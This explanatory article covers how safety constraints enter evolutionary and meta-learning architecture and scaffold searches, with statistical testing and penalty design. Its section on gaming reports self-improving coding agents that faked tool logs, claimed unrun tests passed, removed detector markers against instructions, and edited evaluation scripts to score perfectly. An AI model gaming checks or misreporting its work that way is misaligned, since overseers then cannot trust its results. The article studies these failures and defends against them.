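# Safety constraints in evolutionary and meta-learning search over AI architectures

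## How architecture search works and where a safety constraint can enter

Architecture search is the automated design of neural networks. A neural network passes data through layers of simple operations, and its architecture specifies which operations the layers perform, how large they are and how they connect. Training then sets the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the operations. For decades, people mostly designed architectures by hand and automated only the training. One exception, mentioned in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), was NEAT, a 2002 algorithm that grew a network's connections by selecting the variants that performed best. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (Wistuba, Rawat and Pedapati, 2019) dates the present field to 2017, when two groups found good architectures with reinforcement learning, a method that learns from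 rewards. A third group soon got similar results with evolution.

Each design that a search proposes is a candidate, and an evolutionary search selects candidates by a score called fitness. If the score counts only accuracy, the winning design will be safe only by chance. A safety constraint is a condition, set by a safety requirement, that a candidate or a trial of it must meet, so that safety depends less on chance. For example, a software agent might be required to delete files without permission in at most one run in a thousand. Where such a condition can enter depends on how the search works.

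### The three parts of a search

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) gives the usual description, which divides every method into a search space, a search strategy and a performance estimate. The search space is the set of designs the method can represent. The strategy determines which design it tries next, and the performance estimate scores that design.

Designers have restricted the search space from the start. Wistuba and colleagues recount that one of the 2017 groups left out every network that began with pooling, an operation that shrinks an image by summarising neighbouring points. The aim was to avoid plainly poor or computationally demanding designs rather than unsafe ones, but the same method could exclude unsafe designs before anyone tests them. This would be harder because nobody can tell from a network's plan that it will misread a road sign in fog,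 whereas the plan does show whether it begins with pooling.

Architecture search estimates each candidate's performance because fully training every candidate would take too much computation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Meta knowledge assisted Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search*, cite an early evolutionary search that took 2,750 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Later methods train each candidate only briefly, let candidates reuse weights from one large shared network, or train a second model to predict the score. These shortcuts are useful if they rank designs in nearly the same order as full training would. Fu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Flash*, measured a rank correlation of 88.8% between short and full training for the language models they searched over. That figure is for how well the models predict text, so anyone who wanted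 to rank the same designs by safety after equally short training would have to check whether the rankings still match.

### From layers to scaffolds and code

In a recent example of search over network layers, Fu and colleagues used search to choose how to mix three kinds of layer (standard attention and two alternatives that need less computation, DeltaNet and Mamba2) in a small language model that had to answer within a set time. At that speed, the mixture they found predicted text better than any of the six single-type designs they compared it with.

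Researchers now apply the same method to the scaffolds of language-model agents. A scaffold is the program around the model that sets its prompts, tools, memory and division of work among several model calls. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. They split the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and they include safety constraints in the control logic. A search that can rewrite the whole scaffold may therefore also rewrite the checks meant to restrain the agent, unless someone puts those checks out of its reach. A latency limit on a network doesn't have this weakness, because rearranging the network's layers can't change how latency is measured.

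*GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold search that evolves programs for reasoning and coding tasks while keeping the language model inside them fixed. Across six test settings, its scaffolds answered 82.0% of questions correctly on average, against 72.2% for the best rival search.

Search over code in general grew quickly after Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), in which language models write the variants and automatic evaluators score them. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), AlphaEvolve evolves entire codebases and has matched or beaten the best known solutions on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent runs each branch of the search and experiments on programs between official evaluations. The system produced worse programs when it was run without these experiments.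 A safety constraint that applies only at the official evaluations does not cover these experiments.

### One generation of an evolutionary search

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and replaces part of it in each generation. The system of Ebrahimi and colleagues, for example, has a population of five scaffolds, all written by hand at the start. Each scaffold's fitness is its performance on a fixed set of validation tasks.

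The algorithm begins the generation by selecting parents in tournaments. It draws a few candidates at random, takes the fittest, and repeats this until it has two different parents. In the variation step, a language model receives both parents' code, their scores, and samples of the runs in which each succeeded or failed. It then writes a new program that combines parts of both (crossover) and adds something neither had (mutation). The paper illustrates this with a puzzle in which the player must reach 24 by using each of four numbers once. Both parents solve half the puzzles. One of them checks that the result equals 24, but this check accepts 6 × 4 when the numbers are 1, 3, 4 and 6. The offspring inherits that check and also checks that every number appears exactly once, so it rejects the false answer.

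The system makes two offspring this way and scores them on the same validation tasks as their parents. The five fittest of the seven scaffolds survive to the next generation, with ties going to the older ones.

Fitness alone decides which candidates stay in the population. A scaffold that scores well and leaks private data would stay as long as its score held up, and would pass its code on to offspring. Fu and colleagues use a somewhat different loop, in which a candidate can become a parent only if it also meets the latency budget, and the oldest candidates leave the population whatever their score. The latency budget constrains the search inside the loop, and a safety limit could go in the same place.

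A safety constraint can also enter the search at other points. In *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish restrictions on the changes a search may propose, rules about which changes it selects or admits, and adjustments to the feedback that steers later proposals. For systems that keep modifying themselves, they write the admission rule as a gate G, which is 1 or 0 for each proposed update. If G is 0, the system stays as it was. If G is 1, the update becomes part of the system and every later version inherits and builds on it, so wrongly admitting an update is worse here than in a single search.

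In some recent systems, a coding agent runs the search itself, without the human-written loop assumed so far. *AgentDiscover* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve's fixed, human-designed loop with its own design, in which the agent controls the search and a separate verifier scores the results. Such a search has no fixed selection step to which a designer could attach a constraint. The designer controls only the verifier and any limits the computer system places on the agent from outside.

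### Inner and outer loops

Architecture search also shares a nested structure with meta-learning. In meta-learning, an outer loop chooses a starting point for training, such as a design, initial weights or a learning rule, and an inner loop trains from there on a particular task. The outer loop then adjusts its choice based on how well the inner loop did, usually over many tasks, so that training on a new task goes faster or ends better. Li and colleagues combine the two ideas by first learning a schedule for the learning rate (the size of training steps) and then using it to train each candidate in an evolutionary search.

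Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, set out the mathematics. Write a for the architecture and w for the weights. In simplified form, the two loops are:

Outer loop: choose a to minimise F(a, w\*), subject to G(a, w\*) ≤ 0.

Inner loop: for that a, find the weights w\* that minimise the training loss L(a, w), subject to H(a, w) ≤ 0.

Here F is the error on validation data, and G and H are constraints on the outer and the inner loop.

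The outer constraint G applies to the architecture and its trained weights. It can be used to compare designs and, in meta-learning, performance across tasks. It does not cover behavior during training, so a robot controller that repeatedly fell down stairs while learning will satisfy G if it walks well at the end. G also does not cover tasks that the outer loop never sampled.

The inner constraint H, by contrast, can act at every training step and so limit what happens during learning, but it applies to only one design on one task at a time. If no weights satisfy H for a given architecture, the inner problem has no solution and the outer loop must discard that design. If some weights do satisfy H, it does not indicate whether another architecture would have met the requirement more easily.

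Another problem is that several sets of weights can fit the training data equally well. Shukla and colleagues distinguish an optimistic version of the problem, in which the inner loop picks the solution that best suits the outer loop, from a pessimistic version, in which it picks the worst. The pessimistic version seems right for safety. Two training runs of the same architecture can reach the same accuracy but behave differently in rare situations, so a constraint check on one is weak evidence about the other. A practical approximation would be to train each finalist several times and require the worst result to meet the limit, though this takes several times as much training compute.

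Scaffold search often has no inner loop in this sense, because the model's weights stay fixed and the system only runs each candidate. A constraint on training then does not apply. The counterpart of H is a limit on what a scaffold may do while the search tests it.

### The constrained problem and what it protects

With the loops folded together, the general problem is short:

maximise f(a) over designs a, subject to gᵢ(a) ≤ cᵢ for every i.

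The function f is the fitness, each gᵢ measures something undesirable, and cᵢ is the highest value of gᵢ allowed. For safety, gᵢ will often be a violation rate, the share of cases in which the candidate breaks the safety requirement. A candidate is feasible if it meets every constraint. For example, if one scaffold solves 82% of its tasks and breaks a rule in 3% of runs, while another solves 78% and breaks the rule in 0.5%, only the second is feasible under a limit of 1%. The search would still select the second if the first solved 99% of its tasks with the same violation rate. Many methods relax the constraint by subtracting a penalty from the fitness, in which case enough extra accuracy can outweigh a violation.

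*HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), a survey of architecture search for small devices, gives the formulation common in that field, which limits several kinds of resource use and sets a minimum accuracy. It adds a version for robustness, which also requires a minimum accuracy when disturbances of a stated kind and strength affect the network. This is probably as close as mainstream architecture search comes to a safety constraint, but it covers only the stated disturbances.

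The same inequality can limit either the design a search returns or the trials it runs to find that design. *An affordable hardware-aware neural architecture search for deploying convolutional neural networks* (2026) uses both kinds of limit, though for memory rather than safety. The method looks for networks that fit on a tiny sensor. Three of its constraints protect the user of the returned design by capping the network's working memory, storage and operations on that sensor. A fourth protects the machine running the search by capping the memory that training uses during the trials. Safety constraints can be divided the same way, and meeting one kind does not guarantee meeting the other. For example, a search could wreck many drones before finding a controller that never crashes, while a search in simulation could harm nobody during trials but return a controller that crashes in windy weather.

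The final design also needs more careful measurement than the intermediate candidates. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that rough scores were enough to keep a scaffold search improving, but the final choice among close contenders needed further tests. They measured task performance, but the argument should apply more strongly to a limit that the chosen scaffold must meet.

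A search can't observe a design in use, so it has to estimate the design's behaviour from tests made beforehand. A network could satisfy every constraint when tested and still fail later. Gambella and colleagues describe networks whose weights are stored in phase-change memory, a type of chip in which stored values drift over time. On a standard image task, drift alone can reduce accuracy from 93.75% to 10%, the level of random guessing, within 1,000 seconds.

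### Why published constraints mostly concern hardware

Architecture search began with accuracy as its only goal, and practical limits came later. According to *Adaptive Conformal Filtering for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2026), MnasNet added latency measured on a mobile phone to the reward in 2019, other methods estimated latency from tables of operation times, and by 2020 MCUNet was fitting networks into the kilobytes of memory on a microcontroller. Most constraints are still about hardware. In the tables where Gambella and colleagues summarise hardware-aware methods, every constraint concerns the number of parameters or operations, the size of intermediate results, memory, latency, energy, chip area or minimum accuracy.

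Convenience explains much of this. A program can count a network's operations from the plan alone, and it gets the same number each time. But *SNAC-Pack 2.0* (2026) notes that operation counts correlate poorly with real performance on a device, which is why researchers moved to measured latency. An indirect measure of safety deserves at least as much suspicion as this indirect measure of speed.

Safety takes more computation to measure, because someone has to run the candidate and observe its behavior. Each search by Luo and colleagues proposed 80 scaffolds. Testing all of them on 300 tasks takes about 24,000 runs, and one run may involve several model calls and tool uses. The results are also noisy. The researchers tested each scaffold on its own random set of 60 tasks, then compared pairs whose full scores differed by at most three percentage points. They ranked these pairs correctly 62.6%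 of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Giving every scaffold the same, more informative tasks raised this to 73.2%.

The noise is worse when violations are rare. A scaffold that breaks a rule in 1% of independent runs has about a 55% chance of showing no violations in 60 runs, and about a 5% chance of showing none in 300. A search that tries dozens of such candidates will find some that show no violations by luck.

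More runs reduce that uncertainty, but only for the conditions of the test. If people use the candidate in different conditions (distribution shift), the measured violation rate may be wrong, however many runs went into it.

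## Measuring safety, and how the search exploits errors in the measure

A search can apply a safety constraint only after someone has turned the requirement into a number and set a limit on it. For an agent that must not delete files without permission, the measure could be the average number of files lost per run, the share of runs with any forbidden deletion, or the largest loss in a single run. The choice matters because these measures can rank the same candidates differently.

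### Averages, probabilities and worst cases

Suppose scaffold A wrongly deletes one file in every hundred runs, while scaffold B wrongly deletes 10,000 files once in a million runs. Both lose 0.01 files per run on average, so a limit on average loss admits both or rejects both. A's violation rate is 1% and B's is 0.0001%, so a limit of 0.1% on the violation rate admits only B. A worst-case limit of 100 files per run admits only A.

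A limit on average harm makes sense when harms are small and easy to repair, but it allows a rare disaster if the other runs are harmless enough. A limit on the violation rate keeps violations rare but doesn't limit how severe each one is. A worst-case limit gives the strongest guarantee, but a sample of test runs can't show that a system meets it, because the next run could be worse than any so far. Showing that requires a proof, or a list of conditions short enough to test one by one.

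Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, leave the choice of measure to the person who uses the learning algorithm. Their examples include a tumour classifier whose probability of missing a malignant tumour must be at most 0.1%, and an algorithm that adjusts insulin doses. The insulin example uses an average penalty, with especially large penalties for dangerously low blood sugar. A new dosing policy must not have a higher average penalty than the current one. The user therefore doesn't have to choose an absolute limit, but this rule also allows whatever harm the current policy does.

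A measured violation rate is an estimate, so the requirement needs a confidence level as well as a limit. "At most 1%, with 95% confidence" means a candidate whose true violation rate is above 1% would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

### Why useful work has to count too

A scaffold that refuses every task never deletes a file, so it meets any of these limits. Thomas and colleagues point out the same problem in their framework, where an algorithm that always answers "No Solution Found" counts as safe. They rely on the objective to rank it low. Fitness can do the same in an evolutionary search if a refusal counts as a failed task.

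Partial refusal is harder to notice. A scaffold that refuses 90% of its tasks and breaks a rule in 10% of the rest has a violation rate of 1% across all tasks. If someone persuades it to attempt every task, that rate could rise to 10%. The violation rate among attempted tasks is therefore worth reporting alongside the rate among all tasks.

Measuring usefulness and safety separately can also mislead. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolves scaffolds that write code and scores each scaffold on how often the code works and how often it resists a known attack. If both rates are 80%, the share of tasks on which the code does both could be from 60% to 80%, depending on how many tasks fail both tests. The paper therefore reports the joint rate as its main result. The search still uses the two separate rates, so that the model writing the next variant gets information about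 which property failed.

Some test procedures build in a similar requirement. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a clinical decision policy passes only if its set of possible answers contains the correct one often enough and harmful actions in severe cases stay within a limit. *Available Guardrails* (2026) deals with models that may decline to answer. A model that passes none of the tests must abstain on everything, but it is still included in the summary of how many cases the method can handle. Leaving it out would make the method look more useful than it is.

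### Candidates that pass by luck

Even a well-chosen measure gives misleading results when a search applies it to many candidates and keeps the best. Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidates in 100 trials each, and every candidate has a true violation rate of 2%, twice the limit of 1%. Each has a probability of 0.98^100 ≈ 0.133 of showing no violations, so about 133 will look perfect despite exceeding the limit.

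A real population will probably contain some good candidates as well. If 50 of the 1,000 have a violation rate of 0.5% and the other 950 have 2%, about 30 of the good ones and 126 of the bad ones will show no violations. About four in five of the candidates that look safe are therefore unsafe. If the unsafe ones also perform better, for example because they skip checks, choosing the fittest candidate with no violations is even more likely to select an unsafe one.

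More trials help, and the number needed depends on how many candidates are being compared. For a single candidate chosen before the trials began, 299 trials without a violation support a 1% limit on the violation rate at 95% confidence. If the rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no violations in n trials would be at most 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. If one violation occurs, the same conclusion takes 473 trials.

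This figure doesn't apply to the best of 1,000 candidates. If all 1,000 had a violation rate just above 1%, about 50 would complete 299 trials without a violation. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5%, the tester can divide the 5% by the number of candidates, which allows each one a 0.005% chance of a false pass. Each candidate must then complete 986 trials without a violation.

| Candidates covered at once | Clean trials for each | Trials in total |
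|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 10 | 528 | 5,280 |
| 100 | 757 | 75,700 |
| 1,000 | 986 | 986,000 |

The number of trials per candidate grows slowly, but running them all takes a lot of compute when each trial is a long agent run. All these figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use.

A test this strict also rejects many feasible candidates. A candidate with a true violation rate of 0.5% is within the limit but has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a violation. At 0.1%, the chance is about 74%. The search should therefore target a violation rate well below the limit, so that its final choice is likely to pass.

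### Separate data for the search and the final test

Searching on one set of data and testing only the final choice on another takes far fewer trials than certifying every candidate. With the numbers above, the search uses 100,000 trials and the final test adds 299, instead of the 986,000 needed to certify every candidate.

Thomas and colleagues build this separation into what they call Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. They demonstrated the method on prediction, classification and reinforcement learning rather than on architecture search, but the logic is the same whether the procedure returns a set of weights, an architecture or a scaffold. Write D for the data, S for the whole search procedure and S(D) for the design it returns. In simplified form, the designer of the procedure has to solve this problem:

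choose S to maximise the expected fitness of S(D), subject to Pr(g(S(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here g is the harm measure minus its limit, so a design is acceptable if g is zero or less, and δ is the highest allowed chance of returning an unacceptable design. This chance comes from random variation in the data, since any particular design either meets the limit or doesn't. With δ = 0.05, someone who repeated the whole procedure on many fresh data sets would get an unacceptable design at most about 5% of the time.

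Thomas and colleagues reject the more obvious rule of returning any design that the data show to be safe with 95% confidence, because the selection effect weakens that guarantee as the number of designs grows. If each test has up to a δ chance of passing an unsafe design, the chance of returning an unsafe one from N designs can be as high as Nδ, capped at 100%. At δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 100% with 20 designs, so the rule no longer guarantees any level of safety.

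Their procedure has these steps:

1. **Split the data.** Divide D into two parts, D1 and D2. In their regression example, D1 has 20% of the data and D2 has 80%.
2. **Select a candidate.** Using only D1, look for the single design with the best predicted performance among those that seem likely to pass the safety test. The prediction allows for the form of the test and the size of D2. One version doubles the test's margin of error, to be cautious.
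3. **Run the safety test.** Using only D2, compute an upper confidence bound on g for that one design. If the bound is zero or less, return the design. If not, return "No Solution Found".

The second step deals with feasible candidates that fail. A design that only just meets the limit on D1 would usually fail on D2, so the search doesn't just look for designs that meet the limit on D1. The unequal split fits the scaffold results of Luo and colleagues, which also support saving the most careful testing for the final choice, though it may look odd to anyone used to giving most of the data to training.

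The method of computing the bound makes a large difference. One option is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of costs within a known range b. After m trials, the upper bound on the average cost is

observed average + b √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

For violations that either happen or don't, b is 1. Even with no violations, the bound doesn't fall to 1% until m reaches 14,979, about fifty times as many trials as the exact calculation requires. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are often too conservative, and they also offer versions based on Student's t-test, which they call quasi-Seldonian because the assumptions hold only approximately. The t-test is a bad choice for rare violations because a sample with no violations has no variation, so the margin of error is zero and the candidate passes after any number of trials, even ten. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* uses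 the exact binomial calculation, which avoids both problems.

In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, Thomas and colleagues compared their Seldonian algorithm with a standard algorithm whose objective penalised low blood sugar. The standard algorithm often proposed dosing policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 repetitions, which by the arithmetic above supports a failure rate below about 1.5% in that simulator. It could also improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. The comparison suggests that a penalty in the objective is a poor substitute for a final test, though the two can be used together.

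"No Solution Found" is a useful answer when there is an acceptable design to fall back on. *SNPL* (2025) describes a version for several safety measures, which returns to the existing policy unless the test data support every one of them. A search for a new kind of product may have no existing design to return to, and then the user has to collect more data, change the search or abandon the product. Thomas and colleagues concede that their framework may not suit situations where some decision has to be made.

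#### What happens when the test set is used again

Suppose the safety test returns "No Solution Found", and the team adjusts the search and tests its next choice on the same D2. If each choice is slightly over the limit and has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within 14 attempts is about 51%, even though the reported confidence would still be 95%.

The problem is worse when test results influence the next candidate. A search that receives the list of failed cases can produce a candidate that handles those cases and no others. Dividing the allowed error rate by the number of candidates tested doesn't fix this, because the correction would have to cover every candidate the search might have proposed in response to any earlier result, and there is usually no way to count them.

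One sound way to test more than one candidate is to fix a shortlist before anyone looks at the test results. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* does this and divides the permitted error among all the tests, so the user may pick any candidate that passes. Adding candidates after seeing failures would require a new argument for the guarantee. *StepCOPS* (2026) also fixes its candidates, which are language-model policies, in advance, but it uses Holm's correction. This method tests candidates in order from strongest evidence to weakest, loosens the threshold slightly after each pass, and stops at the first failure. It passes at least as many candidates as equal division does at the same overall error.

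The second way is to collect fresh data for each attempt and fix the number of attempts in advance. A team planning five attempts could allow each a 1% chance of error. If the limit on the failure rate is also 1%, each attempt then needs 459 trials without a failure. The search may use the results of each failed attempt, because the next test uses new cases.

### When candidates game the measure

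Fresh data protect against lucky results, but not against errors in the measure itself. If a detector always misses one kind of violation, a candidate that commits only that kind will have a clean record on any data set scored by that detector, however many trials are run. A search that selects for few detected violations will favour such candidates.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that begins with one coding agent, which edits its own scaffold to create variants. The system tests each variant on programming tasks and keeps an archive of those that can still edit code, from which it draws later parents. In the main experiment, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% over 80 iterations.

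The gaming occurred in a side experiment on false reports. The language model inside the agent sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, reports in its article *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented log then entered the agent's context, so the agent continued as if its code had passed.

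The researchers asked the system to reduce these false reports and gave it a score to improve. Their program added markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. A detector searched the model's own text for those markers, since their presence there would show that the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned the maximum score of 2 if it made no false reports on three programming tasks and used tools in every call to the model.

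Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 by methods such as deleting imitated tool calls from its output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it left the underlying problem unsolved. It had removed the markers from the log, against its instructions, so the detector had nothing to find. Selection by score alone would have ranked this agent above the one that earned its 1.67 honestly, and a larger or newer set of tasks would not have changed that order.

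Yu and colleagues deliberately produced a more direct form of gaming by removing the protections around their scoring files and letting an agent evolve its scaffold. The agent edited the evaluation script, and the run reported 100% on every measure. In other runs, they found candidates that left the script alone but had the search tasks written into them. One of these candidates, from a Darwin Gödel Machine run, treated every security flaw as an out-of-bounds memory read in a particular text decoder. Unlike the removal of the markers, this kind of gaming can be detected by testing on new tasks, because they involve different flaws.

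A falsely high score also affects what an evolutionary search tries next. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single candidate with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that its trick spreads through the population.

To find out how common such changes are, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used a language model to search the published edit histories of five systems for edits that falsified scores or records, used data they should not have, or broke other rules of a fair evaluation. The model flagged at least one such edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations. Across the five systems, the figure ranged from 18.3% to 84.6%.

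These rates are probably too imprecise to take literally. In a separate test with planted edits, the same auditor caught 74.9% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. An iteration can contain many edits, so some flagged iterations may contain only false alarms. The categories also don't depend on intent or on whether an edit raised the score, and they include faults such as incomplete records. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they generated. Even so, the audit suggests that the removed markers were not an isolated event.

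### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The most direct defence is to put the evaluator where candidates can't edit it. Yu and colleagues run each evaluation in an isolated container that has no network access and doesn't contain the held-out tasks. The search may rewrite any part of the scaffold, but they copy the scoring files before each edit and restore them afterwards, so no change to the scorer reaches the evaluation.

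Protecting the scoring files would not have prevented the removal of the markers. The researchers had already hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. But the detector relied on a log that the agent's own code wrote. The evaluator's inputs therefore need protection too, so something outside the scaffold has to record each tool call as it happens. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes a suitable arrangement, in which a fixed interface calls the model, executes the commands and records the run, while the agent may edit everything else in its scaffold. The grading tests enter the environment only after the agent has finished.

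This protection has a drawback, because a search needs information about failures to improve. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), the agent that edits the scaffold can see run records, expected answers and validation scores. The paper describes this access as necessary for diagnosing failures, but also says that it creates many opportunities for gaming. A reasonable compromise is to give the search detailed feedback on its own tasks and none on the final test tasks.

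Safeguards also can't correct a bad rule for accepting candidates. One of Yu and colleagues' searches had every safeguard in place, yet its scores indicated that the code worked and blocked every attack on all 30 tasks, compared with 46.7% of them for the original scaffold. The model that wrote new variants could read the scorer's raw error messages, and the system accepted any variant that didn't reduce the share of working code. When the researchers read the run records, they found that the code wasn't secure. They therefore base their claims for their main method on held-out tasks, where its code both worked and resisted the attack on 86.7% of tasks similar to those in the search and 66.7% of less similar ones.

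### Using several measures

A candidate that games one measure may do badly on another. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, tested this idea in a search for programs that solve logic puzzles. Language models wrote 42 scoring functions, and the system combined their rankings, giving more weight to functions that agreed with the rest. One program ranked second under a fixed scoring function based on expert judgement, but 172nd in the combined ranking. The fixed function had ranked it highly because its solving time grew smoothly on small puzzles, though nobody had tested it on large ones.

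The researchers note that this fails if most of the functions share an error, which is likely when the same language model writes them all. Their method also gives no weight to a function that tends to disagree with the others, which is a problem for safety because that function may be the only one that detects a hazard. It seems better to treat each safety measure as a separate constraint and require a candidate to meet them all. This will reject more good candidates, but an unsafe candidate will pass only if every measure is wrong about it, rather than most of them.

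To be independent, the measures also need to use different sources of information. Two detectors that read the same log will both fail if a candidate alters the log. For the agent that deletes files, a better pair would be one detector that checks the tool record and one that compares the disk before and after the run.

### Inspecting the winners

Inspection revealed both the removed markers and the false perfect score in Yu and colleagues' study. In the first case, Sakana AI says the researchers could trace the high score to a specific edit because the archive records every change and its parent. Inspecting every candidate by hand would take too long in a large search, but reading the changes that led to a handful of finalists is usually feasible.

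Language models can help detect cheating. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* uses a separate agent to read the code of each candidate that passes evaluation, and any candidate the agent flags can't become a parent. Xu scans every evaluation run with a script and has other agents check the suspicious ones. A run would score zero if cheating were confirmed, but Xu's checks confirmed no cases.

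The tests by Wang and colleagues indicate roughly how reliable this is. They planted bad edits in real edit histories, each paired with a harmless edit in the same place, and asked eight language models to find the bad ones. The models found between 24.8% and 86.7% of them. The model that found the most also flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits. If a search made 20 bad edits and that model caught each one independently with 86.7% probability, it would have about a 94% chance of missing at least one.

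An auditor's judgement also depends on what it is shown. Yu and colleagues use a language model to reject edits that fit only the search tasks. They don't show it the failures that prompted each edit, because almost any edit looks reasonable as a response to a real failure, and a judge that sees the failure ends up accepting everything. They calibrate the judge on planted examples, which they admit can measure its sensitivity only to the kinds of gaming they thought of.

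An auditor inside the search loop becomes part of the measure. If the search discards every candidate the auditor flags, the bad candidates that survive will be the ones the auditor misses, and their offspring will inherit the traits that let them pass. A second auditor can examine the finalists, just as held-out data test their violation rate. This auditor should preferably be built on a different model, with findings that never reach the search.

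## Penalties, multipliers and feasibility rules

After measuring each candidate's fitness and violation rate, a search must still choose between a more accurate candidate and a safer one. *Integration between constrained optimization and deep networks* (Bizzarri, Fraccaroli and colleagues, 2024) lists four ways to handle a constraint. The search can reject candidates that break it, penalise them, repair them until they comply, or generate only candidates that comply. Penalties are the most popular, probably because they combine fitness and violation rate into one score and leave the rest of the search unchanged.

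### Fixed penalties

The simplest version subtracts an amount that grows with the violation. With f for fitness, g for the violation rate and c for the limit,

score = f − λ · max(0, g − c).

The penalty weight λ sets how much extra accuracy makes up for a given amount of violation. At λ = 2, a candidate needs two extra points of accuracy for each percentage point of violations above the limit.

Suppose the limit on the violation rate is 1% and the penalty weight λ is 2. Candidate C has an accuracy of 0.92 and a violation rate of 1%, so it incurs no penalty and scores 0.92. Candidate B has an accuracy of 0.94 and a violation rate of 3%, so it scores 0.94 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.90 and correctly ranks below C. Later the search finds D, which also has a violation rate of 3% but an accuracy of 0.98. D scores 0.98 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.94 and ranks above C, even though it exceeds the limit. The penalty worked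 on the early candidates but failed once the search found a larger gain in accuracy, which is what long searches are meant to find.

Any λ above 3 would have kept D out. Keeping out every infeasible candidate requires a much larger λ. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so an infeasible candidate can gain at most 0.08 over C. If each violation rate comes from 1,000 test runs, the smallest possible excess is 0.001, and any λ above 80 is enough. But at that weight, a candidate that shows 12 violations in 1,000 runs instead of 10 has its score cut by the equivalent of 16 points of accuracy, and the difference may be due to chance.

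Noise also biases this penalty towards caution, because overestimating the violation rate can raise the penalty, but underestimating it can't push the penalty below zero. In tests of 100 runs, a candidate with a true violation rate of exactly 1% receives an average penalty of 0.0037λ, although its penalty should be zero.

When few candidates are feasible, a penalty that grows gradually with the violation helps guide the search because it scores near misses better than designs far outside the limit. For this reason, the reward in *Adaptive Conformal Filtering for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* replaces an earlier yes-or-no memory penalty with a gradual one. Its latency penalty applies even to networks within the latency budget. A safety penalty that worked the same way would favor fewer violations at any level, which is reasonable, but it wouldn't enforce a limit.

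Some evolutionary methods change the penalty as they go. *Memetic Viability Evolution for Constrained Optimization* (2018) describes one that sets each constraint's weight by the number of iterations in which candidates violated it. Gambella, Pomponi and colleagues (2024), in *NACHOS*, use the share of feasible candidates in the population, φ. Their search minimises

φM + (1 − φ) · max(0, M − limit),

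where M is the number of operations a network performs. Early on, when almost nothing is feasible, φ is near 0 and only the excess counts. As φ approaches 1, the search tries to reduce M everywhere. That suits a search with few feasible candidates at the start, but it has an odd consequence at the end. With φ at 1, going over the limit costs no more than an equal increase below it, so the limit itself no longer affects the score.

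### MnasNet's multiplicative reward

*MnasNet* (2018), a search for image classifiers that run on phones, multiplies instead of subtracting:

reward = accuracy × (latency / target)^w.

The exponent w is negative, so higher latency lowers the reward. The researchers had observed that doubling the latency usually raised accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. They wanted two networks that differed in this way to get the same reward, and solving 1.05 × 2^w = 1 gives w ≈ −0.07.

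The latency target was 75 milliseconds. The three networks the researchers present had latencies of 78, 84 and 103 milliseconds and accuracies of 75.2%, 75.6% and 76.7%. The formula gives them rewards of 74.99, 75.00 and 75.02, so the network that missed the target by 37% scores marginally higher than the other two. The researchers intended this because they wanted one search to produce several good trade-offs. They also tried a strict version, in which the reward equals accuracy when latency is within the target and accuracy multiplied by target/latency when it is above. That search concentrated on faster networks, which avoid the penalty.

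The exponent is hard to set when a search must reach a particular latency. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) typically had to run seven searches with different exponents to hit a target. They had to retune whenever they changed the search space or algorithm details, because a small shift in the available trade-offs can move the highest reward to a very different latency. With a large exponent, which makes the penalty strict, the search sampled networks near 75 milliseconds when the target was about 85. The search learns a probability for each design choice, so sampling close to the target would often have produced a network that exceeded it. Noisy safety tests would probably push an evolutionary population away from the limit in a similar way.

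Bender and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty for any distance from the target, above or below. With a target of 84 milliseconds, the architectures their searches found averaged 84.1, compared with 79.5 for those found using MnasNet's reward. This penalty can't work for a safety constraint, because it would penalise a candidate for breaking the rule less often than the limit allows.

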